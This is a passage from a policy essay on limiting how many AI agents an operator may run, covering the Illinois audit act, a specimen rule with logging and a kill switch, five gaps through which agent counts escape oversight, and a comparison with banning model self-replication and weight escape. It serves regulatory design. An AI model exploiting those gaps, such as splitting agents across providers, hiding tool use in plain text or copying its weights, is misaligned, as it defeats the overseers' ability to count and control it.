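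Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, places its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, though the company may require it to read them on site and may restrict its note-taking. In July 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the act as the only US AI law with a third-party audit requirement. Two members of Congress have released a draft bill under which the federal government would license such auditors, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

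The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company follows its own framework. If the company promised in its framework that no more than 20 agents would work together, the auditor could ask for the logs, and a breach could cost the company up to $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. If the framework didn't mention the number of agents, the auditor would have no limit to check. A company could also raise its limit, as long as it published any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

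The maximum fine for a first violation is only 0.2% of the minimum revenue at which a company has these duties. Publicity may matter more, because the company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report. The act also protects employees who work on serious safety risks and report violations. They may be the only people who know that a log is incomplete. The act doesn't cover companies that make a harness but don't train large models.

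### A specimen rule

A rule for a medium-sized software company might read as follows. The numbers are illustrations.

1. The operator may run at most 200 agents at once and start at most 5,000 a day, across all its sessions, accounts and providers. At most 20 agents running at the same time may be able to exchange messages or files.
2. An agent is any process in which a model chooses and uses tools, whatever the product calls it. Resuming a finished agent counts as starting one.
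3. No agent may run more than two layers below the root. A session that an agent starts is one layer below that agent.
4. No agent may hold a permission that its parent lacks. No agent may read model weights or obtain computing power that the operator has not assigned to it.
5. The harness must record each agent's identity, parent, depth, permissions, start and stop times, and the limits in force. The operator must send a fingerprint of the log to an independent body every hour.
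6. Only a named officer may change a limit, and never to a value above those in this rule. The harness must record the change before it takes effect.
7. The operator must be able to stop every agent, and cancel any scheduled to start later, with one command.

Limiting depth to two and group size to 20 would keep most of the reported benefit of subagents. A company that runs large evaluations would need the regulator to allow a higher total, but could keep the same group size.

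The limit on connected agents is the hardest part to check because almost any shared service can carry messages, as the July agents' message board showed. The log would have to list every service an agent could write to, and someone would have to test whether the groups were separate. For OpenClaw, IMDA recommends a simple test of this kind, in which the organisation tries actions that its controls should block.

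The officer in the sixth clause also needs real authority. Tomašev and colleagues warn against a "moral crumple zone", in which a person without meaningful control takes the blame for a system's failures. An officer who signs whatever number the product team requests would be in that position.

### Five ways around the rule

The rule's definitions cover all the cases below, but a definition works only if someone can count the agents.

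| Case | Who could close the gap |
| :- | :- |
| Separate sessions | The harness maker on one machine, the model provider across several |
| Resumed agents | The harness maker |
| Calls to another provider | Nobody alone; providers could do it together |
| Agents on a user's own hardware | Nobody; a cloud host could partly close it for rented machines |
| Limits the user can raise | The harness maker in a closed product, or the model provider |

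A harness maker can keep track of separate sessions on one machine by passing the parent's identity and depth to any session an agent starts. If the sessions run on different machines, the two copies of the harness may have no record of each other, but the model provider receives requests from both. The provider can count the agents if every request identifies the agent that sent it. Otherwise, it could estimate the number by sorting requests into separate conversations.

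When an agent resumes, the harness has to check the limits again and record a new start time under the agent's existing identity. The daily total then has to count starts, because a count of identities would miss the agent's second period of work.

Calls to another provider are much harder to count. A customer with accounts at three providers could run 200 agents at each, 600 in total, and still appear to each provider to be within the limit. The providers could report to a shared register, but customers would need one verified identity everywhere, and whoever kept the register could see in detail who used AI and when. A simpler safeguard is to block agents from connecting to other providers. IMDA reports that the drug company MSD restricts agents in outside vendors' software to those vendors' own systems by default. An inspector could test such a block more easily than count agents across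 several companies.

Even a single provider could miss some agents. An agent's requests to the model normally include a list of tools, which distinguishes them from an ordinary chat. But a user could describe the tools in plain text and have a script carry out the commands the model writes. The provider would then have to infer from the conversation that the model was acting as an agent.

A user with a downloaded model can remove the limits from an open-source harness and keep no log. If the model runs on a rented server, the cloud host knows who rented the chips but usually not how many agents they serve. The host could still estimate the maximum number of agents. A server that generates 2,000 tokens a second can run about 100 agents at 20 tokens a second each, so the host could ask customers with much more capacity than that for their logs. Hardware also limits how many agents can run on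 a machine in someone's home or office, but no outsider can check what runs there.

The maker of a closed-source harness can build in a maximum that users can't raise the limit above. Users of an open-source harness can remove that maximum from the code, so the model provider would have to enforce it. OpenAI could do this in its Responses API, where its servers already apply the limit.

### Limits, a ban or both

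The case for limits is clearest when a developer's coding agent starts three subagents to review a program. On a broad reading of the Beijing statement, this might be illegal without approval that the statement doesn't define. Under the specimen rule it is lawful, and the developer can use the log to prove it. The developer knows in advance what the rule allows, and an inspector can check whether more than 20 agents are connected. A legal limit would also protect careful companies from less careful competitors. Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents competing on speed and price may avoid expensive safety checks unless regulation requires them.

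A supporter of a ban could reply that the problem is the loose definition of copying. If the ban applied only to copying weights, the three subagents would be lawful without any numerical limit, and limits would lose much of their advantage over a ban. But this narrower ban would also permit a tree of a million agents, as long as they all used weights that the operator had loaded, so it would still need limits to restrict that kind of growth.

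The most serious objection to limits is that they apply only to systems that run inside the harness. A model that has copied its weights to a stranger's server uses no approved harness, sends no agent identity and keeps no log. The rule would restrict companies that already cooperate, but not the escaped systems that proponents of a ban fear most.

A defender of limits can answer that a ban wouldn't bind an escaped model either. Both rules have to work before an escape, through the people who build and run the model, and the fourth clause would make escape harder by denying agents access to weights and outside computing power. This is only partly convincing, because the harness or sandbox may have flaws that nobody knows about, as OpenAI's did in July. Unlike a limit on the number of agents, a ban on the capability would require the developer to find out whether the model could copy itself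 if those controls failed, and not to release it if it could.

Using both rules would be better than choosing one. A ban could forbid any model to move its weights to a machine its operator did not choose, and require developers to test for that ability before release. Limits could govern agents that use weights the operator has already loaded. Three subagents would be lawful, a connected group of 1,000 would breach the limits, and a single escaped copy would breach the ban. Inspectors would compare the harness's logs with the provider's to enforce the limits, and would need capability tests and records of access to the weights to enforce the ban. The Illinois General Assembly's act will already require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer, so auditors there will examine part of this evidence from 2028.

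The limits on launching agents and the ban on self-replication would need a clear boundary between them, because providers routinely copy model weights between their own servers. The ban would have to allow this, but a provider might let an agent manage its servers, and that agent could then order copies of its own model. The rules could require a person to approve each new data centre or outside company that receives the weights. That person would have far fewer decisions to make than if they had to approve every copy, so they could examine each one properly.

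Neither rule would do much about models whose weights are already public. A person can lawfully download such a model, put it on a private machine and let it start as many agents as the hardware can run.
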